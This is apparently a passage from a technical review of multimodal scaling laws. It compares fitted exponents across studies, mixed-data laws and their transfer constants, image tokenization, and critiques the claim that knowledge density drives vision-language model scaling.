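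Sparsity seems to lower the exponent, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between Shukor and colleagues' main results, which are for dense models, and those of Wu and colleagues, who trained sparse ones. Shukor and colleagues' sparse models had an exponent of 0.361 for the average loss, and in *Beyond Language Modeling* the exponent for text fell from 0.47 in dense models to 0.41 in sparse ones. Chen and colleagues' sparse models also had an exponent well below 0.5 for text.

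The way researchers count parameters explains a little. Shukor and colleagues counted all the parameters in their dense models, while Wu and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table takes up a larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving it out makes a series of models seem to grow faster. Brown and colleagues' largest backbone, for example, has 11 times as many parameters as their smallest, but 15 times as many without embeddings. For these backbones, the effect would turn an exponent of 0.50 into roughly 0.53. It would be larger for the much smaller models in Wu and colleagues' series, though Chen and colleagues also left out the embeddings and still got 0.42 for text.

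The choice of loss does not explain the gap either. Shukor and colleagues got nearly the same exponent for each of their three losses as for the average. Wu and colleagues used training loss instead of validation loss, which makes little difference when a model sees almost every token only once.

A more likely cause is when in training the teams measured the loss. Shukor and colleagues lowered the learning rate towards the end of each run and recorded the final loss, whereas Wu and colleagues took many readings from a single run at a constant learning rate. Whatever the model's size, their runs also began with about 17 billion tokens of warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero. At small budgets, a large model would have seen so few tokens that it was still warming up or had only just finished, so it would look worse than it should. The best size would then appear to grow faster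 with compute than it does. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

The exponent also depends on the estimation method. From the same runs, *More Than Seeing* reports an exponent of 0.649 when fitting a parabola to the losses at each budget, and 0.578 when taking the model with the lowest loss at each budget. The 0.07 difference is more than half the gap between Wu and colleagues' text exponent and Shukor and colleagues'. Comparisons within one study are therefore much safer than comparisons between studies.

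### What holds for the shape and for the exponents

The evidence for a common shape is good. Besides the successful prediction for 8-billion-parameter models, Brown and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to the losses of backbones with up to 3.2 billion parameters and used it to predict the losses of those with 6.4 billion. The average error was 1.9% for captions and 0.45% for text.

However, both tests only doubled the model size. The largest run in any of these studies used about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs, while Chen and colleagues estimate that training Kimi K2.5, a recent Chinese multimodal model, took about 10^25, roughly 300 times as much. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that curves that fit text runs equally well gave widely different forecasts when extrapolated that far.

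Whether the exponents of multimodal models resemble those of text models depends on which loss is measured. A multimodal model's loss on plain text behaves much like a text model's. Replacing the images with padding did not change this loss, and adding or removing an encoder barely changed it in either Brown and colleagues' or Chen and colleagues' experiments.

How the loss on captions scales is less settled. Shukor and colleagues found nearly the same exponents for captions as for text, but in Brown and colleagues' fits, the data exponent β is 0.19 for text and between 0.54 and 0.77 for captions, depending on the design. Under these fits, ten times the compute would remove about 20% of the reducible loss on text and 37% to 48% on captions.

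Those caption exponents are not very reliable individually, since each design had only 17 runs to determine five constants. The model with an encoder and the one with early vision-only layers had similar caption losses throughout, yet their fitted values of α were 0.27 and 0.40. The gap between captions and text is too wide to attribute to imprecise fits, but it may reflect how the captions were written. Brown and colleagues trained on captions from a single model, whose style is easy to learn. With the same backbone, encoder and number of tokens per parameter, the loss was 1.10 on these captions and 2.83 on the original descriptions from the web.

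Multimodal models follow a scaling law of the same form as text models, at least for a fixed mixture of data and within the tested range. Researchers have not found a single set of exponents that fits all multimodal models, and the exponents from text models are a reasonable first guess only for the loss on text. A developer who wants to predict the loss on captions has to fit new constants for each architecture and each source of captions.

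## How image tokens differ from text tokens

The models in the studies above take images as input but predict only text. Many newer models also generate images, so their training loss includes their errors on image tokens. This loss shows more directly how learning from images scales, but the results depend on how developers turn an image into something a model can predict.

The simplest way to model images is to predict pixels one after another. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Compute-optimal training took over 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for text. The team points out that a pixel carries far less meaning than a word.

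Developers usually prefer larger units. Some use a separately trained tokenizer that replaces each region of the image with a code from a fixed list, and the model predicts the next code as it would predict the next word. Others use diffusion, in which the image remains a set of continuous numbers. During training, developers mix random noise into these numbers, and the model learns to recover the clean image. The loss is a squared error instead of a log probability, so its value can't be compared with a text loss, but the exponents for the best model size and token count can still be compared.

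### How much faster image data must grow

For *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained models from scratch to predict text token by token and images by diffusion. A frozen vision encoder turned each image into 256 tokens. At each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes and looked for the size with the lowest loss, separately for text and images.

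| Models | Loss | Exponent for the best size (a) | Exponent for the best number of tokens (b) | Best tokens grow with model size as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | text | 0.47 | 0.53 | N^1.13 |
| Dense | images | 0.37 | 0.63 | N^1.70 |
| Sparse | text | 0.41 | 0.59 | N^1.44 |
| Sparse | images | 0.36 | 0.64 | N^1.78 |

The last column follows from the two before it. If the best model size N grows with compute C as C^a, then the compute needed grows as N^(1/a). The best number of tokens grows as C^b, and therefore as N^(b/a). For dense models, b/a is 0.53/0.47 = 1.13 for text and 0.63/0.37 = 1.70 for images, so the ratio of image data to text data grows as N^0.57. That ratio is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at 1 trillion.

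These factors describe how the ratio grows, so a trillion-parameter model doesn't necessarily need 51 times as many image tokens as text tokens. They also compare different budgets, because a given model size is best for images at a much larger budget than for text. A developer who trains one model on both therefore has to either give it too few image tokens or train it for longer than the text alone would justify.

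In sparse models, the gap between the two token exponents shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05. By the same calculation, the ratio then grows as N^0.34, where N is the number of active parameters, or about 5 times at 100 billion and 10 times at 1 trillion. Tong and colleagues see this as a reason to use sparse models, but the gap narrows almost entirely because sparse models need more text data, while their need for image data barely changes.

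Text seems to benefit more than images from extra parameters, and less from extra data. Results from a sparse model with 13.5 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer are consistent with this. Far more of its experts specialised in text than in images, even though training encouraged equal use of all experts.

The factor of 51 is much less certain than the direction of the effect. If the size exponent for images were 0.40 instead of 0.37, the factor would be 13, and if it were 0.34, the factor would be about 280. An error of 0.03 is plausible, since Wu and colleagues got exponents that differed by 0.07 when they applied two estimation methods to the same runs. The extrapolation is also long. The team compared finished models only up to 10^21 FLOPs, whereas a dense trillion-parameter model would use about 10^26 on text alone at 20 tokens per parameter.

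### A scaling law for mixed data

Separate curves for text and images don't show how one kind of data affects the other. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, proposed the first widely used law for pairs of modalities, based on over 250 runs with seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code. Their law takes the average of the two single-modality losses, subtracts a constant for what the modalities gain from each other, and adds competition penalties that shrink as the model and the data grow. The gain outweighs the competition only beyond a certain model size and amount of data. They tested the law by training a 30-billion-parameter model on speech and text, which clearly outperformed models trained on either one alone.

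That law assumes equal amounts of the two kinds of data and gives one result for the pair. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions. They trained sparse models on text, images and audio in 268 runs, with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters and up to 150 billion tokens. The models received images as codes from a list of about 131,000. Every image had a caption. Half the images came before their captions and half after, so the models learned both to describe images and to generate them.

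The law has the Chinchilla form for each modality, but with an effective model size and effective data in place of the raw numbers:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(c(1 − h))

D_eff = U × φ(r) × e^(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)

N is the total number of parameters, h is the modality's share of all training tokens, and U is its number of unique tokens. The function φ(r) is the value of r passes over those tokens, and h₁ and h₂ are the shares of the other two modalities. The constants c, v₁ and v₂ measure how much the modalities interfere with each other. If a model trains on one modality and sees each token once, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla formula.

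**Capacity sharing.** The constant c measures how much of the model is available to one modality when others share the training. The fitted values are −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for audio. When a modality supplies 10% of the tokens, the model therefore learns that modality as if it had 66% of its parameters for text, 47% for images and 19% for audio. For images, this reduction raises the penalty for limited model size by nearly half.

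**Repetition.** The value of repeated passes follows the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues used for text, with the constant R\* fitted separately for images and audio. For images, R\* is 1.00, so the second pass is worth 63% of a pass over new data, the third 23%, the fourth 9% and the fifth 3%. The total value of all passes can't exceed that of two passes over new data. Five passes over 5 billion image tokens count as 9.9 billion new tokens, although the model processes 25 billion. The measured losses fit this estimate, since these runs did no better than runs with 15 billion unique tokens, and did worse in the larger models.

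Text tolerates repetition much better than images do. In Chai and Xiong's runs, a second pass over the same text was worth nearly as much as fresh text. Part of the difference may come from the models, since Khandelwal and colleagues cite evidence that sparse models overfit repeated text faster than dense ones. Nobody has run the same test on images with dense models. In the smallest models, repeated images were almost as useful as fresh ones, and the gap between them grew with model size, as Lovelace and colleagues found for text.

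**Transfer.** The constants v show whether tokens of one modality make those of another more or less useful. The value is −0.558 for the effect of images on text and −0.583 for the effect of text on images. Suppose that a developer trains a model on 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens. Images make up 1/11 of the mixture, so the effective amount of text falls by about 0.558 × 1/11, or 5%. The images thus cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. (The exact exponential gives 49.5 billion.)

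Text loses little in the mixture, where the penalty for limited text data rises by less than 2%. Images lose much more because they are the smaller part of the mixture. The 100 billion image tokens count as only 59 billion, and the model's effective size for images is 46% of its real size.

Audio had no measurable effect on text or images. Images interfered most with audio, at −0.795.

### How well the law predicts

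Khandelwal and colleagues tested the law on three runs not used to fit it. In one, they trained a larger model from scratch, with 12.6 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. In the other two, they took a model already trained on 100 billion text tokens and continued training it on all three modalities.

| Held-out run | Tokens in the mixed stage (text / images / audio) | Error, text | Error, images | Error, audio |
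|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion parameters, from scratch | 185 / 7.5 / 7.5 billion | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 8.3 billion, continued with little text | 10 / 20 / 20 billion | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 8.3 billion, continued with mostly text | 40 / 5 / 5 billion | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

Eight of the nine errors are below 2.6%. The exception is the error for text loss in the run that continued with little text. That loss jumped when the mixture changed and did not recover within 10 billion text tokens. A law based only on total token counts cannot represent such a jump.

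Small percentage errors are easier to achieve when predicting image loss, because most of that loss is irreducible. The fitted irreducible loss E is 5.67, and the observed losses are between 6.2 and 6.5. An error of 1.7% of the total loss is therefore about 13% of the reducible part. The other two image predictions are still good by this stricter measure, with errors of about 1%.

The law can predict the loss well even if some of its constants are wrong. Refitting it without the repetition term raised the average error by 49%, and refitting it without capacity sharing raised it by 38%. Removing the transfer terms left the average error unchanged and only raised the worst error from 2.2% to 2.6%. The transfer constants also varied a lot when the team fitted the law to smaller ranges of model sizes. The constant for the effect of images on text ranged from −0.04 to −0.58, so in the example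 above, the images could cancel between 3 and 53 billion text tokens.

Khandelwal and colleagues expect their coefficients to depend on the tokenizers, the training objective, the design of the sparse model and the quality of the data, so they offer the law as a form that developers should refit to their own set-up. They have not tested the law on more than a trillion tokens or on models with much more than 10 billion active parameters.

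The law also leaves out how much of the data is paired, meaning that an image and its text appear in the same example. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) kept the amount of each modality fixed and varied the share that came in pairs. One of their tasks was to judge whether a sentence about two photographs was true, which requires both the sentence and the photographs. Models typically stayed at chance until they had seen about 2,500 pairs, and extra unpaired data did not help. On ordinary visual question answering, where the question alone often gives away the answer, the first few pairs made a large difference and later pairs made a modest one.

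The experiment used small classifiers, so its threshold won't carry over to large models. But it shows why it matters that every image in Khandelwal and colleagues' runs came with a caption. A developer can't use their constants to estimate the value of images without captions or frames from silent video.

### Why the best splits for images disagree

Khandelwal and colleagues found that model size and the number of tokens should grow equally with compute for both text and images, each with an exponent of 0.50. Their image result conflicts with that of Tong and colleagues, who found exponents of 0.36 for model size and 0.64 for tokens in sparse models. If compute grows a thousandfold, the best number of image tokens grows 32-fold by Khandelwal's estimate and 83-fold by Tong's.

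One possible reason is that the teams counted parameters differently. Khandelwal and colleagues used total parameters, while Tong and colleagues used active ones for their sparse models. From the smallest to the largest model in the 2026 mixture study, the total count grows 18-fold but the active count only 10-fold, because embedding tables make up a large share of the small models' active parameters. Converting the fit to active parameters raises the token exponent for images from 0.50 to about 0.55, and leaving out the embeddings lowers it to about 0.46. The difference in counting can therefore explain at most a third of the gap. It also can't explain why Tong and colleagues found 0.63 in dense models, which have no inactive parameters.

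The fit is also uncertain. The main results give a model-size exponent α of 0.50 for images, but an appendix gives 0.568 for what should be the same fit, which would change the token exponent to 0.53. Fits to only the two or three smallest model sizes imply token exponents of 0.31 and 0.62. With four or more sizes, the estimates stay between 0.49 and 0.53, so if the true value were 0.64, chance alone would be unlikely to produce them.

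The difference between using codes in one study and diffusion in the other could matter more. Nobody has compared the two directly in otherwise identical models, but there is evidence that the choice of codes alone can shift the exponents this far. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) trained models at Microsoft to predict the next frames of a video game. The token exponent was 0.51 when a tokenizer turned each frame into 256 codes and 0.37 when a larger one produced 540. (Another fitting method gave 0.48 and 0.22.) Yan and colleagues saw a similar shift with pixels, where higher resolutions favored putting more of the compute into model size.

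The best tokenizer may change with the compute budget. According to *When Worse is Better* (2024), image generators do best with 256 tokens per image at low compute and with 576 at high compute. A developer who improves the tokenizer as budgets grow would get results that depart from any scaling curve fitted with a fixed tokenizer.

The most likely reason, however, is that the two teams measured different abilities. Tong and colleagues measured only how well a model generates images. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated their image loss by averaging two tests, predicting a caption from an image and predicting an image from a caption.

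Yan and colleagues judged the same pixel-predicting models by how well a simple classifier could recognise objects from the models' internal features, and by how realistically the models completed an image from its top half. The amount of training data had to grow three to five times as fast for the best completions as for the best recognition. These models used no diffusion, so the difference came from the task.

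Results for models that only read images also suggest that the large need for data in *Beyond Language Modeling* comes from generating images. Wu and colleagues scored only words, and their token exponents were below 0.4 for both plain text and multimodal data. There is little sign of the same need in models that only describe images or answer questions about them.

### Text helps a model read images more than it helps it draw them

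The average also hides opposite effects of text on understanding and generating images. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law separately for each test, the transfer constant from text to images was +0.400 for understanding and −0.716 for generation. The combined value of −0.583 comes mainly from generation.

In the earlier example with 1 trillion text tokens, the 100 billion image tokens count as 144 billion for understanding and as 52 billion for generation. This makes sense because a model that predicts captions can use what it has learned about language from plain text, while predicting image codes draws on very different patterns. A forecast for a vision-language model that produces only text should use the positive constant, because the headline value would give the wrong direction for the effect.

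In the refit, the team estimated new values for E, A, B and the transfer constants but kept the same exponents for both tests, so it remains unknown whether understanding and generation have different exponents in these models. They also give no margin of error for the two constants, which matters because the transfer terms varied so much in other fits.

The negative effect on generation is the more doubtful of the two. Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of text and image data, using 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of each. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently lowered the diffusion loss and improved the match between generated images and their prompts. They suggest that better language understanding helps a model follow the prompt.

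A difference in architecture may explain the conflict. Tong and colleagues by default give text and images separate feed-forward layers, which contain much of a model's parameters. When they replaced shared layers with separate ones, both text prediction and image generation improved, so text and images do compete when they share parameters. In the sparse models of Khandelwal and colleagues, text and images could have used different experts, but they used the same ones in almost identical proportions. If this explanation is right, text interferes with image generation only in models where the two share parameters. No experiment has yet measured how the transfer constants change with the architecture.

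Image data can also harm text prediction, but most of that harm may come from the captions rather than the images. Tong and colleagues trained every model on 520 billion tokens of text, and some on another 520 billion tokens of visual data. Adding video without any text slightly improved the prediction of web text, while adding images with captions from the web worsened it more than any other mixture did. Text loss rose more when the captions differed more from ordinary web text in style and content, and captions rewritten by a model differed the most.

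In a compatible result, Wu and colleagues replaced images with padding and found that the text loss hardly changed. Captions could therefore account for most of the −0.558 effect of images on text that Khandelwal and colleagues measured, since their image data always included captions. If so, a developer could reduce the interference by writing different captions for the same images.

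## The claim that knowledge density drives multimodal scaling

The content of captions may affect more than a model's text loss. Zou and colleagues, most of whom work at the phone maker vivo, argue that the amount of knowledge in the data determines how well vision-language models scale.

Zou and colleagues observe that vision-language models, unlike text models, often gain little from more data or a larger size. They think the common response, adding visual question answering (VQA) data and other kinds of task, rarely helps because most questions about an image only rephrase what a good caption already contains. In their view, extra training data help only if they expand the model's "knowledge frontier", the range of objects, relations and facts it covers. Their "related but distinct principle" is that knowledge matters for both kinds of model, but the token count is a worse guide to it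 for images and captions than for text.

Some older results support the premise. *Rethinking Overlooked Aspects in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that expanding the first training stage from 20 million to 100 million samples did not help models built on three different language backbones. One model lost 3.3 points on the SEED-Bench benchmark. However, the studies that measured loss found smooth improvement with more data. Zou and colleagues' main evidence for weak scaling is a comparison of Qwen models.

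### The Qwen token counts

Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models. Its last three generations of text models trained on 7, 18 and 36 trillion tokens, while the corresponding vision-language models trained on 1.4, 4.1 and 2.2 trillion. The newest vision-language model can compete with or beat its predecessor despite training on fewer tokens, so Zou and colleagues conclude that token count alone does not explain progress.

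The developers' reports largely confirm these numbers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three training stages that total 36 trillion tokens, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists four that total 2.2 trillion. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) also gives 7 and 18 trillion for the two older text models. The one discrepancy concerns Qwen2-VL, for which *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives 1.4 trillion tokens and the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives 1.2 trillion.

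The comparison is misleading for another reason. Each vision-language model starts from the trained text model of its own generation, so it also benefits from all of that model's text. In the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes an earlier vision-language model from vivo, the developers add the two amounts together for Qwen2.5-VL and get 22.1 trillion tokens. The same sum for all three generations rises every time:

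| Model | Text tokens behind the backbone | Tokens in the multimodal stages | Of these, tokens that trained the whole model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 8.4 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 22.1 trillion |
| Qwen3-VL | 36 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 38.2 trillion |

Much of the apparent drop from 4.1 to 2.2 trillion tokens comes from a difference in how the vision encoders were trained. The Qwen2.5-VL total includes 1.5 trillion tokens used to train only a new encoder. Qwen3-VL uses an adapted version of an existing encoder, SigLIP-2, whose earlier training is not counted. The number of tokens used to train the whole model fell only from 2.6 to 2.1 trillion. The multimodal stages also include plain text, so these figures overstate the amount of image data.

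More recent models do not continue the decline. Qwen3.5-Omni's main multimodal stage used about 4 trillion tokens, though nearly half were audio and only 0.95 trillion were images (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026). Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B* used four times as many vision tokens as its predecessor, and the company also improved the data.

The Qwen figures suggest that a vision-language model can improve without more multimodal tokens. But the improvement could be due to 18 trillion more tokens of text just as well as to denser image data.

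### Replacing visual questions with captions

To test whether VQA data add knowledge, Zou and colleagues trained the same 2.9-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures, for about 100 billion tokens each. Every mixture was 40% plain text and 15% other multimodal data, such as exercises in reading text in images, locating objects and operating apps. The remaining 45% differed between mixtures.

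The baseline mixture had 28% captions and 17% VQA data. For the caption-only mixture, the team replaced the VQA questions with captions that a model wrote for the same images. For the third mixture, a model wrote new questions, usually 5 to 15 per image, using only the text of such captions.

The team tested the models on public benchmarks and on vivo's internal "business" tests, which include locating text, reading tables and understanding phone screens. These are the average scores out of 100, with one public benchmark, MMBench, also shown separately:

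| Tests | Baseline with VQA | Captions only | VQA rebuilt from captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General multimodal (9 tests) | 60.2 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| MMBench alone | 75.1 | 70.0 | 73.7 |
| General text (3 tests) | 51.3 | 50.6 | 51.2 |
| Business multimodal (10 tests) | 40.3 | 40.4 | 38.9 |
| Business text (4 tests) | 66.7 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

The averages are close, but scores on individual tests differ more. Without VQA data, the MMBench score fell by 5.1 points, which accounts for the whole drop in the general multimodal average. On the other eight tests, the caption-only model was slightly ahead of the baseline.

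The drop on MMBench is probably real, because it recurred in the team's later experiment, where the score fell by 2.7 and 5.5 points in the two mixtures without VQA data and by only 0.1 in the one with it. MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so VQA data may mainly teach a model how to answer such questions. That would fit the view that VQA data adds format and not knowledge, but anyone forecasting benchmark scores would still have to account for its effect.

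Rebuilding the questions from captions recovered most of the loss on MMBench but lowered several business scores. One screen-understanding score fell from 38.1 to 28.0, text location from 77.9 to 72.6, and table understanding from 44.7 to 40.1. These tasks depend on exact positions and individual table entries, which a caption can easily leave out, so the original VQA data probably contained some information that the captions lacked.

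The experiment also changed more than the format. When the team removed the VQA data, it added newly written captions, which may have been more detailed than the original ones. If detailed captions help, they could have hidden a loss from removing the questions. Zou and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the captions, but many such models are trained on VQA data. If this one was, that training could have influenced which details the captions included, so the caption-only model may have benefited from VQA data indirectly.

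The team also does not report the model's starting weights. The general text scores are too high for a model of this size trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, so at least the language backbone must have had earlier training. vivo's own BlueLM-2.5-3B has an encoder and a backbone of the same sizes. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, its text model used 9.3 trillion tokens, followed by a joint stage of 4 trillion tokens that included VQA data. If the experiments began from a model that had already been through such a stage, even the caption-only model had seen plenty of VQA data. This objection does not apply if they began from the text model.

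### Training on denser captions

To test whether denser data help, Zou and colleagues built new training samples by combining images. A model labelled each image with its category, attributes and main objects. The team then paired images from the same broad category that differed in detail. A model discarded pairs whose connection would be hard to explain to a young child, and wrote a caption for each remaining pair that described and compared the two images. For a separate set of interleaved data, a model wrote one long text about each group of three or more related images.

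The team trained the same model on four mixtures for about 50 billion tokens each. In two, paired captions or interleaved data replaced both the original captions and the VQA data. In a third, paired captions replaced only the original captions.

| Tests | Baseline | Paired captions, no VQA | Interleaved data, no VQA | Paired captions with VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General multimodal | 59.3 | 59.2 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
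| General text | 49.6 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Business multimodal | 39.7 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 44.0 |
| Business text | 65.6 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 66.4 |

The mixture that kept the VQA data produced the best multimodal results. When both mixtures had paired captions, keeping the VQA data raised the general multimodal average by 1.1 points and the business multimodal average by 2.4. These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that VQA data add little. Without VQA data, paired captions left the general multimodal average practically unchanged.

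The average gain of 1.0 point over the baseline on the nine general multimodal tests is also uncertain. About two thirds of it comes from MM-Vet, a benchmark with only about 200 questions. The changes vary so much between tests that the average has a standard error of 0.7 points.

The gain in business multimodal tests is larger, at 4.3 points, but nearly all of it comes from tests of locating text, locating objects and understanding screens (two tests), not from the tasks that seem to depend most on knowledge. Scores for recognising objects and for extracting attributes from documents each fell by about 1.4 points. It is unclear why comparing two images in words would help a model locate a button, especially as the paired captions were written under instructions not to mention layout.

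Zou and colleagues designed the interleaved data to be denser, but the data lowered the general multimodal average by 2.1 points, which is a problem for the theory. They suggest that the long texts matched the images less precisely and diluted the useful information. They never report the density of these data, so the result could mean either that density did not help or that the data were not dense.

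In the printed example, five photographs of food become a story about a mother who cooks dinner for her family. Much of the story is invented, such as the children's excitement about dessert, and a model can't learn to connect such details with what the images show.

All three new mixtures improved the general text scores, but the largest gain should be read with caution. With paired captions and VQA data, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 64.1 to 71.0, which accounts for about 70% of the gain in the text average. The test has only 198 questions, so that rise amounts to about 14 questions.

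It is also odd that the models scored 64 to 71 on GPQA-Diamond but only 30 to 33 on MMLU-Pro, a broader test. In the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, all the models score higher on MMLU-Pro, and BlueLM-2.5-3B gets 60.2 on MMLU-Pro and 46.0 on GPQA-Diamond when it answers without extended reasoning. The labels probably weren't swapped, since most of the GPQA scores exactly match values that an average of three attempts at 198 questions can produce.

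Without GPQA, the average of the other two text tests still rises by 1.4 to 1.8 points, and the interleaved data give the largest increase. The same data give the worst results on images, so the new texts may just have been better training data for language. This would agree with Wu and colleagues' finding that multimodal data help text prediction almost entirely through the words they contain.

### What the density score counts

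Zou and colleagues measure the knowledge density of a training sample by having a language model list and count its distinct elements, such as objects and relations. The paired captions averaged 32 elements per sample, 45% more than the average of 22 in the original captions and VQA data.

But a paired sample contains two images. If an original sample contains one, the paired captions have 16 elements per image, about 27% fewer than the original captions. Some of those elements describe how the two images compare, so even fewer describe each image on its own.

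The length of each sample also matters, because the experiment fixed the number of tokens, not the number of samples. Zou and colleagues write that many paired captions are about as long as ordinary ones, but their printed example is several hundred words long, while the two original captions together have fewer than a hundred. They do not report elements per token, which would show whether the model received more information from the same number of training tokens.

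The score is also a poor measure of the knowledge frontier, since it counts elements separately for each sample. A thousand captions that mention a brown dog on grass would all score well, though a model would learn almost the same thing from each. For a dataset, the relevant number is the size of the union of all the sets K(x), which counts each fact once. Pairing images that are already in the dataset adds comparisons between them but no new objects.

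Rewriting a caption can even remove rare knowledge while adding more statements. In the printed example, one original caption is a headline that names the Korean actress Kim Go-eun and the film *Canola*. The rewritten caption mentions neither. It describes a young woman and an older woman in a rural setting, then adds a long comparison of romantic and family relationships.

The counting instructions cover observable facts, such as a cat's colour, as well as moods and evaluations, such as a cosy atmosphere. They don't distinguish rare facts from common ones. The count is based only on the text, so it doesn't show whether a statement is true of the image. Zou and colleagues fairly call the measure an approximate proxy, but it is closer to a measure of how detailed a description is than of how much a model could learn from it.

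### A claim about scaling without a scaling curve

Each experiment used one model size and one token budget, so the results can't show how the benefit of denser data changes with scale. If denser data reduced the loss by the same proportion at every budget, it would lower the coefficient B in the scaling law. The curve would start lower but have the same slope. If density drove scaling itself, the exponent β should change as well, or the results should follow the number of distinct facts more closely than the number of tokens. A team would need to test at least three or four budgets at two levels of density to distinguish these two cases.

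Zou and colleagues state that performance correlates more strongly with semantic coverage than with task diversity, but they compare the density of only two sets of data and calculate no correlation. They also don't vary the number of task types beyond removing one, VQA, which leaves several others in the mixture.

The two experiments allow a rough comparison between more data and denser data, because their baselines used the same mixture but one trained on 50 billion tokens and the other on 100 billion.

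| Tests | Gain from twice the tokens | Gain from paired captions with VQA |
|---|---|---|
| General multimodal | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| General text | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Business multimodal | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Business text | 1.1 | 0.8 |

On general multimodal tests, doubling the number of ordinary tokens thus helped about as much as the denser captions did. The business multimodal row is less reliable. The two baselines differ by 32 points on information extraction and by 18 points in the opposite direction on text location, which suggests that the tests or the scoring changed.

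The appendices contain the prompts for the models that prepared the data and some sample captions, but no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much the scores would vary if the team trained the same model twice. The length of training is also unclear. The paper gives 4.33 billion samples and about 100 billion tokens for the VQA experiment, or about 23 tokens per sample. But a single image takes roughly 180 tokens in BlueLM-2.5-3B, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

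Zou and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge density is probably "necessary but not sufficient" for scaling, and that reasoning and abstraction may need other changes to training or architecture. They also call for a formal theory of how knowledge, data and model size interact. No independent replication seems to have appeared since they published in April 2026. Their results make it plausible that better captions can improve a small model at a fixed budget, but do not establish what drives multimodal scaling.

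### Concept frequency and 100 billion image-text pairs

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that content matters by measuring it across whole datasets. The researchers compiled 4,029 concepts, mostly objects and scenes, from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they counted the examples in five collections of captioned images where it appeared in both the image and its caption, using a text search for the captions and an automatic tagger for the images.

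They then tested 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with texts, and 24 generated images from text. In both groups, performance on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training examples of that concept grew tenfold. The pattern remained when they took a set of 200 million training samples and removed the 50 million most similar to the tests, and when they used entirely artificial data.

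This is the visual counterpart of what Kandpal and colleagues found for facts in text, and it supports the broad idea that a model's knowledge depends on the content of its data. But this finding is about how often a concept appears, while Zou and colleagues count how many different things one sample mentions. Ten new facts in one caption give the model only one example of each. If learning a concept takes many examples, a denser caption helps little unless its facts recur elsewhere in the data.

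The same pattern could also explain weak multimodal scaling more simply. If each equal gain in accuracy takes ten times as many examples, progress will look slow even when it is regular. Udandarao and colleagues found that concepts follow a similar long-tailed distribution across datasets, so a larger sample from the web contains more examples of nearly every concept in about the same proportions. As long as developers draw on such sources, the token count can be as good a guide for images as it is for text.

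Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, came closer to separating content from the amount of training. At Google DeepMind, they collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained models that match images with texts on all three sets, always for 100 billion examples in total. A model therefore went through the smallest set 100 times, the middle one 10 times and the full set once. These are the error rates of the largest model:

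| Test | 1 billion unique pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying common objects (ImageNet) | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the caption for an image (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Recognising landmarks | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Locating where a household photo comes from (Dollar Street) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Increasing the number of unique pairs from 1 to 10 billion improved all four results. Increasing it to 100 billion made no significant difference on the standard tests, which mostly use Western images. But it clearly helped on tests with images from many parts of the world, and it also helped with languages that are rare on the web. With the same amount of training, new content thus kept helping, but mainly on tests that required rare knowledge.

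The composition of the data also mattered. Raising the share of each of seven rare languages to 1% improved performance in those languages with little effect on common ones. Keeping only the pairs that an automatic quality filter preferred reduced cultural diversity. A developer who selects or rewrites data for quality can therefore narrow the range of knowledge without noticing.

These results come from models that match images with texts and may not carry over to models that answer questions. Wang and colleagues tested this by using the trained image encoders in PaliGemma, a small vision-language model. Whether they froze the encoder or trained it further, the average scores with encoders trained on 1 billion and 100 billion unique pairs differed by no more than 0.3 points. Either the language backbone and later training made up for the encoder's gaps, or the tests included too little rare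 knowledge to reveal them. The public benchmarks that Zou and colleagues used may also include too little rare knowledge.

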